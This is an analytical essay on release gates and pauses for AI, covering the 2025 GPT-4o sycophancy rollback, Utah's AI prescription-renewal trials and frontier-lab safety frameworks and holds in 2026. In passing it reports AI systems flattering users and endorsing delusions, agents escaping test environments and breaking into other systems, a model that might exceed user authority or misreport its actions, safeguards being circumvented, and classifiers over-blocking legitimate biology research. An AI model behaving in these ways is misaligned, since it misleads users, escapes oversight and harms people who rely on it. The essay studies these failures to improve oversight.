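Harm can also be detected within days. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had recognized a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

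OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Results from automated tests were good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. The developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials (Willison, 2025).

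User approval was a bad outcome to measure here, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believes this made the problem worse. A stricter limit on user ratings would not have helped, because this fault would have made the ratings look better. The testers' unease was vaguer but pointed to the real problem. Such judgments can serve as a trigger if someone records them and the company decides in advance how to respond, for example by holding a release if two of its five testers object. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

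OpenAI could react within days because anyone who chatted with the model could see the fault, and because the company could replace the model for everyone from its own servers. The Epic model's failures were harder to notice because they were alerts that didn't appear, and Epic couldn't replace the model for everyone in the same way.

Even so, a product of this size can affect many people in a few days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, or at least 71 million on an average day, though not all of them used this model. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. The company detected a change in the model's behaviour, not the injuries it may have caused. Its account doesn't estimate how many people made a bad decision during those days, and that would be hard to find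 out.

### Harms that appear too late

Some harms appear so slowly that counting them can't protect the people already exposed. For example, software might make 200 decisions a day and wrongly reassure 1 patient in 1,000, whose disease becomes obvious six months later. By the time the first of these patients falls ill, the software would have made about 36,000 decisions and wrongly reassured about 36 people. Suspending it then would help them only if doctors could find and recall them. The Swedish mammography trial had the same difficulty with interval cancers, which doctors could count only after the women had gone home with clear results.

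Monitoring an earlier sign of harm sometimes helps. For example, a clinic could watch for abnormal blood test results instead of waiting for organ damage, provided that those results predict the damage.

Other harms are never counted. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and others, which found 943 reports of adverse events involving 823 AI devices in the FDA's database between 2010 and 2023. That is little more than one report per device in 14 years. Because a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as a reportable event, the database can't show whether the devices were very safe. In Europe, it can be hard even to tell which devices use AI. The Greek news site Newsbeast describes a 2026 study that found 386 medical software products with AI functions in the EU's device database. The database itself made the use of AI apparent for only 28 of them.

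Counting harmful events doesn't work when a single one could be catastrophic. The sequential test above can't stop a system before the fifth event, and the first could kill thousands of people. A clean record doesn't help much either, because by the rule of three it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to show that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000. Near misses are more frequent, so a developer could count misuse attempts that its safeguards blocked, or occasions when staff caught a system exceeding its permissions. A rise in these would be a good reason to stop, but a low number would be weaker evidence of safety because a serious attempt could go unnoticed.

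Under the rule for waiting, the decision that protects people from all these harms has to come before release. It must therefore rely on evidence other than injuries, such as tests on past cases with known outcomes, attempts by outsiders to misuse the system, or proof that an independent device will block a dangerous action.

For delayed harms, a gate can also limit how many people are exposed before the first results arrive. If the software in the earlier example handled ten patients a day for its first six months, about two people, instead of 36, would be on course for harm when the first case appeared.

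## Do release gates work for health AI?

Releasing health AI to a small group of patients first protects everyone else only if someone studies the early results and is willing to block a wider release. In American health care, that role may fall to a federal regulator, a state office, a hospital or nobody, depending largely on what the developer says its software is for.

### Clearance, exemption and recall

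The FDA generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Most AI devices reach the market through clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Clearance often doesn't require a trial to test whether patients do better. A program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms could be cleared because it performs about as well as an earlier program, even if nobody knows whether the earlier one saved lives.

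In 2016, Congress exempted some software for clinicians from needing clearance. The exemption covers programs that advise health professionals without analysing medical images or signals, as long as the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that recommends stopping a drug, and shows the doctor the interaction and the guideline behind its advice, might qualify. Programs that read heart traces or advise patients directly wouldn't.

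The exemption makes the clinician's review the main safeguard, and the trials with planted errors give reason to doubt that this review is enough. The law requires only that a clinician *can* check the reasoning. A stricter rule would also require evidence of how often clinicians catch mistakes, perhaps from a similar trial that the developer runs before claiming the exemption. A trial would take a small company time and money, so the requirement makes most sense for advice that could kill someone if wrong, such as the dose of a blood thinner.

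Clearance covers the product that the FDA reviewed, and a significant change normally requires another review. Manufacturers can avoid a second review by agreeing on the changes and tests with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. A plan might let a company retrain its mammogram software on images from a new scanner if the new version still finds at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed set of images. The choice of measure matters because a plan that tested only overall accuracy would probably have allowed the worst sepsis model in the AEGIS study.

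Manufacturers usually start recalls of faulty devices themselves. Recalling software may only mean sending out a corrected version. The number of recalls is a poor measure of whether this gate works, because a device with none may be safe or may have faults that nobody has noticed. The time between the first injury and the correction would be a better measure, as it is for the Therac-25.

Insurers also influence how widely software spreads. In July 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, proposed a separate payment category for clinical services that software performs, such as interpreting heart traces and retinal images, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Running an autonomous system on one more patient costs very little, so the law firm warns that a fee for each use could increase spending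 without a clear link to better health. Medicare could use payment as a gate by asking for evidence of benefit first.

### Utah's gates for prescription renewals

None of these federal gates had stopped Doctronic's prescription renewals when the trial began. Becker's Hospital Review reported at the time that the FDA had taken no position and considered the matter outside its purview. A former FDA chief counsel thought the agency might defer to the state, or might eventually decide that the company needed federal authorization. Utah's agreement leaves federal law in force, but while the FDA does not intervene, patients depend mostly on the state's own stages for protection.

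The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs those stages. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the office's objectives as observing and learning, protecting the public, and fostering innovation. The state says it has no financial interest in any company's success. But an office that has to foster innovation may find it harder to stop a company from moving to the next stage than one whose only job is safety.

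The permitted drugs include statins, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. According to Medical Economics (2026), the software must refer a patient to a physician if she reports worrying symptoms, if it detects a possible interaction between her drugs, or if any other safety flag appears. The agreement also requires a referral if information conflicts, if the case falls outside the clinical guidelines, or if the pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Patients can have only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician in person or by video.

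Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians were still approving every renewal in advance about seven months into the trial. The company may have attracted too few patients, so the delay alone doesn't show that officials held it back. The results of the first five months, scaled here to 1,000 requests, show what physicians thought of the software's decisions.

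| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| The software recommended a renewal | 720 |
| … and the first physician agreed | about 655 |
| … and the first physician wanted more information | about 65 |
| … and neither the first nor a second physician endorsed it | about 22 |
| The software referred the patient to a physician | 280 |
| … and the physician thought this appropriate | about 193 |
| … and the physician thought it overcautious | about 87 |

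The state could report 91% agreement for the software, based on the first physician alone, or 97%, counting every renewal that at least one of two physicians endorsed. But the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so her review could only raise the agreement rate. If she had also reviewed the 655 that the first approved, she would probably have questioned some of them. Sending her a random sample of those approvals along with the disputed cases would give a fairer figure.

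Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal based on the information that the software had collected. If the software did not ask about dizziness, the physician may not have known that the patient was dizzy. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun. An evaluator could find out what the software had missed by phoning some of the patients.

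In an earlier update, when the trial was about three months old, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and physicians as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. This is mildly reassuring about common errors but provides little evidence about rare ones. Even if 250 patients had gone without a serious injury, a rate of up to 1.2% would still be plausible by the rule of three.

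The evidence about individual drugs is even thinner. If 250 patients each renewed one of the roughly 190 drugs on the list, each drug would average only 1.3 patients. The first stage could end without including any patient on apixaban, and the software could then start renewing it without a physician's prior approval. The signed agreement sets the total at 250 patients, but Becker's describes a stricter arrangement in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. The list has at least nine classes, so that would mean 2,250 prescriptions or more.

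Accounts of the next stage differ too. Under the agreement, physicians check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. The office's director can amend the company's plan in writing, so both accounts could be correct at different times. If the company now plans to sample 10%, physicians would check only that sample before anyone has seen how the software performs without prior approval.

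### A pass mark for acne cream

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more trials of clinical AI. One lets Nolla Health's software choose and prescribe acne treatments after examining pictures of a patient's face. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the size of each stage, and Holland & Knight gives the conditions for moving to the next.

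| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs | Write new and repeat prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels |
| Physicians check before sending | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physicians check afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Pass mark in the agreement | None | 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" |

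A hard stop is a reason why a patient can't have the drug or must see a physician immediately. The Nolla trial has the kind of gate that the Doctronic agreement lacks, although an acne cream is likely to cause redness, dryness and peeling at worst, while a mistake with a blood thinner can be fatal. Under Nolla's rule, Doctronic would have failed with 91% agreement and passed with 97%, so a pass mark is of limited use without a set method of counting.

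Suppose physicians must agree with at least 95% of Nolla's prescriptions for its first 100 patients, with one prescription each. Nolla has a 92% chance of passing if its long-run agreement rate is 97%, but only about a 6% chance if that rate is 90%. So this part of the gate can distinguish a fairly good system from a mediocre one.

The other part sounds stricter but may be weaker. If only five of the first 100 patients have a hard stop, software that misses 45% of such patients could still catch all five. The state could fix this without endangering anyone by testing the software on a few hundred invented patients who shouldn't receive the drug.

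### What the objections changed

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the service was live. It warned in its letter of 20 April that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. This harm is harder to notice than a bad reaction, because a patient may feel fine on a drug from 2015 and answer every safety question correctly, even though a newer drug would halve her risk of a stroke. The reviewing physicians would approve the renewal, and nobody would record an error.

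The next day, the state refused to suspend the trial. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing reasoned that the service already met the usual standard of care because a physician approved every renewal. That is a good answer about the first stage if the physicians review carefully, but it doesn't address what happens once physicians stop approving renewals in advance. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board with its own concerns and urged it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

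The objections may still have had some effect. The state's slides list several changes to the trial, including outside checks of the company's data, stricter requirements on health records and clearer terms on liability. The state also removed one drug from the list, according to the slides, or two, according to HealthDay. Officials set up a joint working group with the board as well. They might have made these changes anyway. The link is clearer with Nolla, which met the board before its trial began. As a result, according to HealthDay, a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews.

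In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello of Stanford also argues that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at first. One Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and the other hopes to add some injectable drugs later. If the company converted all the overcautious referrals into renewals, the software would renew about 807 of every 1,000 requests instead of 720. The additional 87 would be cases that it had previously referred as too uncertain to approve, so the earlier results would be a poor guide to them. After a change of this size, the software should return to prior approval, at least for such cases. The state says it isn't rushing to make the software less cautious, and it has put Mello on its advisory group for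 health care AI.

The agreement's expiry date is its only gate that requires no evidence of harm. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the company can request one extension of up to another 12. Officials must then decide whether to continue, whereas under a permanent permission critics would have to prove that the state should withdraw it. Officials need time to make that decision well, but the state also has about 40 proposals for new trials to evaluate and has asked the medical board to help.

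Officials can't judge whether the first stage was too long or too short without also knowing what patients gain. Three months in, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them later. Some users had told it that they liked being able to make requests at any hour and in several languages. Doctronic says that many people come back for a second or third prescription, which suggests that they find the service convenient but doesn't show that they would otherwise have gone without their medication.

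### Inside hospitals

A hospital can refuse an FDA-cleared tool or insist on a way to turn it off. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other hospital technology leaders now want a tool's shut-off designed before launch.

It is sensible to design the shutdown procedure early because turning off the software is only part of the job. Suppose a program sorts head scans by urgency, and a hospital finds at 2 a.m. that it has been putting bleeds at the bottom of the list. Somebody has to put the waiting scans back in order of arrival, and a radiologist has to recheck the ones the program marked as routine. The emergency department also needs to know that results will take longer. A rehearsal would show whether the night staff can do all this in 20 minutes or need three hours.

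Health systems reject some AI tools before launch. *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere still rule out certain uses of AI. Refusing a tool protects a hospital's own patients from its errors but also denies them any benefit, and it doesn't protect patients at other hospitals that buy the same product. If hospitals ran rejected tools on old cases and published the results, others could learn whether the refusals were justified.

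Hospitals seem to pay less attention to oversight after an AI system launches. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all of the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight ends when the software goes live.

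That conclusion is too strong. The studies may have left out existing oversight arrangements, particularly if their researchers were mainly interested in accuracy. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and reported everything, they could plausibly include no cases of formal oversight when as many as 22% of such projects had it. But the finding fits the history of the Epic sepsis model, since no hospital had to count the cases it missed. To avoid this, a hospital could give nurses a button for reporting wrong alerts and missed cases, and name the person who must read the reports each week.

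### Chatbots that skip the stages

Doctronic also runs a free health chatbot, which the agreement with Utah doesn't cover. When the company applied for the trial, it said it had handled more than 14 million chats since 2023 and served tens of thousands of people a day. The chatbot discusses people's symptoms on the same website that handles the renewals, but without a supervised first stage.

There is a case for treating the two differently, because a pharmacy acts on a prescription, while someone who reads a chatbot's answer can ignore it or consult a doctor. Doctronic offers a video visit for $39. But someone with chest pain who reads that it is probably indigestion may not consult a doctor. The chats are also anonymous by default, so the company would find it hard to learn that a user had died the next day.

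When Doctronic compared its chatbot with clinicians on 500 urgent-care consultations, the treatment plans nearly always matched, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the other cases preferred the chatbot's diagnosis in 36.1% of them. In the remaining cases, about 61, they didn't judge the chatbot's diagnosis to be better. The important question for safety is how many of those 61 patients had something urgent that the chatbot would have missed. All 500 patients also consulted a clinician, so the study doesn't show what happens to people who rely on the chatbot's answer alone.

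A release gate for health chatbots could use scripted patients. Doctors would write several hundred cases, some of them emergencies, and testers would type them in as ordinary people might, with vague descriptions and missing details. The test would have to include mild illnesses too, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by sending everyone to hospital.

Suppose 20,000 people a day use a chatbot and 1% of them have an emergency. If the chatbot misses 5% of emergencies, it wrongly reassures 10 people a day. If it also sends 5% of everyone else to hospital, it causes 990 needless visits a day. A regulator would have to decide how many needless visits are acceptable to prevent one missed emergency, and it should set limits on both errors before seeing the results.

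The developer would need to repeat the test for every new version. A company can replace a chatbot's model overnight, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and users may not notice. A faulty medical answer is also much harder for users to spot than flattery, since most people ask because they don't know the answer.

### Britain's proposal for learner plates

Britain's medical regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has published 44 recommendations for regulating AI in health care. They come from an independent commission that consulted more than 12,000 people, including patients and clinicians, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*.

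One proposal would give a new model the equivalent of the L plate that learner drivers display in Britain. Health professionals would try it out under close supervision before wider use. This resembles the first stage in Utah, and it has the same weakness unless the regulator decides what the model must do to pass. Learner drivers must pass a test to get a licence, however long they have driven without an accident.

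The MHRA would also monitor products continuously after approval, withdraw approval from those that stop working effectively, and penalise developers whose products fall below required standards. The agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, argues that AI products keep changing after approval because they learn from new data. Most medical AI is locked, meaning it does not learn after approval, but drift can still affect it, so it needs monitoring too.

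The power to remove a product is the most important of these proposals. It would work best with a stated performance threshold, such as a minimum share of cancers found, because "stops working effectively" is vague enough to allow a dispute like the one over the Epic model.

Another recommendation would give patients a right to know when AI is involved in their care. However, a University of Edinburgh study described in Eastern Eye found that people could be less willing to disclose sensitive matters, such as past substance abuse, if they knew that AI was processing the consultation. A patient who hides her opioid use could receive a drug that is dangerous with opioids. This risk is a reason to let patients turn the software off, as some patients of Henrietta Hughes, a GP who worked on the report, already do. It doesn't justify concealing the use of AI from them.

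These are proposals, so no product can have lost its approval under them yet. About 40% of British GPs reportedly use AI to write consultation notes, and the main safeguard is that a doctor checks and corrects them. For tools that are already this common, a learner stage would come too late to limit the number of patients exposed, so safety would have to depend on monitoring instead.

### How to tell whether a gate changed an outcome

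Utah's first stage changed what happened to some patients, because physicians asked for more information about roughly 9% of the renewals the software recommended. We don't know whether this prevented any injuries. In some cases it may only have made patients wait for drugs they needed, especially since the second physician usually thought the extra information was unnecessary.

When the trial moves to its second stage, the state could test whether prior approval works by choosing at random which renewals a physician still checks before they go out, instead of ending prior approval for everyone at once. Physicians would check the rest within a day of their going out, so they could still phone the patient. An independent panel would then compare how many patients in each group received a drug they shouldn't have, and how many ran out of tablets while waiting.

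If 3% of renewals are wrong without prior approval and 1% with it, the trial would need about 765 renewals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 1,530 is about 50% more than the second stage would provide if each of its planned 1,000 patients renews one drug. Serious injuries are much rarer, so detecting a fall from 2 per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000 would take about 23,500 renewals in each group. Utah would have to pool its results with other states to reach that number, and they would all have to record injuries in the same way. Doctronic has already talked to regulators in Arizona, so this is a good time for states to agree on how to record injuries.

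## Do release gates work at AI laboratories?

An AI laboratory tests what a frontier model could do and holds the release if the model's safeguards aren't good enough. It can't wait for the harms it fears most, such as an epidemic or an attack on hospital computers, to happen before it acts. Utah can learn from a wrong prescription renewal because a physician can find the error and phone the patient.

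The practice goes back to 2019, when OpenAI considered its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company released smaller versions first. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since published rules for such decisions, so that less depends on the judgment of a few managers at the time.

### From capability threshold to release

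Staff first test whether a new model reaches a capability threshold. If it does, they build stronger safeguards, and someone senior decides whether these are good enough. The company can then release the model to everyone, limit it to selected users, or withhold it.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, the *Preparedness Framework* also requires them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The stricter rule makes sense because an unreleased model can still do harm. Thieves might copy its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run it themselves, or the model might exceed its limits while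 staff are testing it.

A group of OpenAI's internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approving the release, testing further or adding protection. OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for the company's revenue, makes the final decision on whether the model is safe enough to sell.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it is too vague about how sure OpenAI has to be. Two honest people could disagree about whether a safeguard "sufficiently" reduces a risk, and the rules don't settle the disagreement. The post adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. This gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI had its first model that might be Critical and was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's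 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic's rules are called the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the third version, highlights the parts that seem most important. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and keeps a roadmap of planned safety work. Senior executives, the board and a trust that appoints some of the directors each have a chance to veto a big advance in capability beforehand. The commentator calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

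When safeguards aren't ready, OpenAI's rules forbid it to deploy the model, while Anthropic's give several people the power to refuse deployment. Anthropic has dropped an earlier pledge to pause, so much depends on whether those people use that power. OpenAI's rule is closer to a pause trigger, but it sets no numerical threshold, which leaves plenty of room to dispute when it applies.

Release gates also miss models that a company keeps for itself. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's report of August 2026, discusses an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. The commentator doesn't know why Anthropic kept it back but suggests it may be specialised for internal tasks or too dangerous to release. In either case, only rules on internal use would limit what it does. OpenAI's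 *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

### When tests can't rule a danger out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. The evaluations were only a few days old, and OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the framework, a model has Critical cyber capabilities if it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them with little or no human guidance.

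OpenAI paused any work on Astra that failed to meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model had critical cyber capabilities. It also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company took the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

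Acting on "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable here because testers who see no successes have learned little about what a patient attacker could do. Suppose a model fails all 50 of its attempts at a dangerous task. By the rule of three, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. Even at a 1% success rate, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

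The same precautionary reasoning can be taken too far. A developer could run a weak test, say the results can't rule out danger, and restrict a harmless model. That would rarely suit a company that wants to sell the model, but it might suit a nervous regulator. A precautionary rule works best if the developer must also keep testing until it can give a firmer answer.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later, with the most powerful cyber features limited to a small group of testers. The gate seems to have affected which features most people got much more than when they got the model. This may be the right result when the danger comes from one kind of request, since a doctor who uses the model to summarise research doesn't need its hacking skills. But it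 depends on users being unable to get around the restrictions.

### Biology and access by application

Release gates are most relevant to public health in biology. A small trial offers little protection when a single user could start an epidemic, so AI laboratories grant access in stages, based on who the user is and what the work is for.

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is available to all users because it has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing biomedical research or defensive security work can apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that check requests and block the risky ones. They block most biology research tasks, and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead.

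This is less drastic than withholding the model from everyone, but it can burden some users more than others. A university scientist working on a vaccine may have to fill in forms to get help, and a small laboratory in a poor country may find the application harder than a large drug company does. Any lost research is easy to overlook because nobody publishes a count of the experiments that didn't happen.

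Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The number of blocks can't confirm this, just as an approval rate can't show whether a reviewer catches errors. Suppose users send 100,000 biology requests, 100 of them dangerous, and the old classifier blocks 1,000. A classifier that blocks 40% fewer would block 600, and those could include all of the dangerous requests or none of them.

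| Classifier (invented figures) | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Total blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |
| New version, if it is more precise | 95 | 505 | 600 |
| New version, if it is merely more lenient | 57 | 543 | 600 |

Both new versions would please scientists and block 40% fewer requests, but the lenient one would let through 43 dangerous requests instead of five. To tell them apart, testers have to send requests they already know are dangerous and count how many get through.

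Finding out whether a model has reached a biological threshold is even harder. Answering biology exam questions is different from working at a lab bench, where people spill things and misread instructions. An AI laboratory could randomly assign novices to use either a model or ordinary internet searches while they carry out harmless tasks that need similar skills.

Such a trial has to be large if few novices succeed. If 5% would succeed without the model and 10% with it, researchers would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 in each group, they would have only about a one in four chance, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be poor evidence that the model is safe. Researchers could learn little from even a large trial of novices about people with more training, who may benefit more from a model or need it less. They would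 also be testing the model that existed when the trial began, and a newer one might be out by the time they finished. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months, which is hardly enough time to recruit the novices, train the staff and analyse the data.

A developer should therefore want a clear result with a recent model before relying on such a trial to relax safeguards, but it can add safeguards on much weaker evidence.

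### Releases that companies held back or restricted

OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted models several times in 2026. Some of these decisions came after a summer in which agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into other organisations' systems, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports.

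| Date in 2026 | Model | Trigger | What stopped | Length, and condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June, announced in April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic judged it too dangerous for the public | General release | About four months, until Anthropic had a version with safeguards for general users |
| Mid-year | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government directives | Use of models already released | Temporary; Anthropic has since released newer versions |
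| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity | The most powerful cyber features, for most users | No end date; depends on safeguards |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns among OpenAI's researchers after internal tests | The planned October release | No end date |
| Announced 30 November | New Anthropic frontier models | Anthropic found its misuse classifiers below standard | General release | Until the classifiers improve |
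| Announced 30 November | An Anthropic frontier model | Testing and monitoring weren't finished | Full use by Anthropic's own staff | While Anthropic tested further and strengthened its controls |

Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview was the longest in the table with a known end. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the hold probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A hold protects people only if the company keeps the model secure, and the same Tech Trenches post reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

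Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a model that passed a laboratory's release gate and then caused trouble. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes the cautious roll-out as justified but reports that somebody apparently got around the safeguards shortly after the release. Its account is unclear about what followed between Anthropic and the US government. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) says that earlier Fable and Mythos models were pulled because of government directives, so Anthropic's own rules didn't catch the problem. The suspension took the model away from people who had built their work around it.

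KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had voiced safety concerns. The company was worried that the model might exceed the authority a user had given it or misreport what it had done. For example, an agent that books a patient's scan has permission to use the hospital's calendar, but not to cancel someone else's appointment to make room.

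This is roughly the opposite of what happened with GPT-4o, when OpenAI overruled testers who felt that something was off. But the company has set no public standard for what would be good enough. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomes the decision and warns that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. If OpenAI retrained GPT-6.1 Astra on 200 failed tasks until the model passed them all, the company would still need new tasks to find out whether the model had learned to respect limits or only to pass those 200.

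Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also points out that testing one agent doesn't predict how a group of agents will behave. A release gate that tests a single copy of a model could therefore approve it for a job that a hundred copies will do together.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

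*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes several steps that news reports often confused. The six-week delay applies to training the company's next model, though CyberScoop, for instance, describes it as a delay in releasing the latest one. The hold on general releases has no fixed length and ends when Anthropic's misuse classifiers reach the standard the company thinks more capable models need. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes between the two. A third step limits internal use to protect against what a model might do inside the company.

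Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay, and Scripps News notes that the company had kept releasing models in the preceding months. These releases are consistent with a real pause, because Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" paused general release of *new* frontier models, and a classifier can be good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for a stronger successor. If a more capable model gives ten times as much help with an attack, a classifier that lets through 5% of dangerous requests would have to let through only 0.5% to keep the expected harm the same. Amodei didn't name the models he was holding back, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the company is withholding.

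The essay also announced that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Alignment here means getting a model to follow its users' intentions and behave in line with human values. These moves may matter more than the six-week delay, because the staff will still be working on safety after it ends. Business Today adds that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that figure is hard to interpret because one serious flaw can matter more than 10,000 trivial ones.

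Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. It can use the model for alignment and security work as soon as the model is approved for internal use. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees the delay as a small first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve itself.

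The waiting period is an unusual release gate because the release it delays is to the company's own researchers. It gives staff two weeks to notice a fault before the model helps to build its successor. Whether they notice depends on how they use that time. If a model tends to write code that hides its mistakes, staff might discover this by testing it, but not by simply waiting for the embargo to end.

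### Training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic also made three decisions in 2026 to pause or delay training.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Trigger | What stopped | Length, and condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | An incident in July, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | About two weeks for the first, and until 28 August for the large run; the work had to meet new security requirements |
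| September | OpenAI | An incident involving a research model | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until OpenAI had tested and strengthened its security |
| November | Anthropic | Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before it began | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January; longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both reasons for the August pause. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not continue the affected work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.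 That is the right kind of condition, because a fixed two-week pause would have ended even if nobody had fixed anything.

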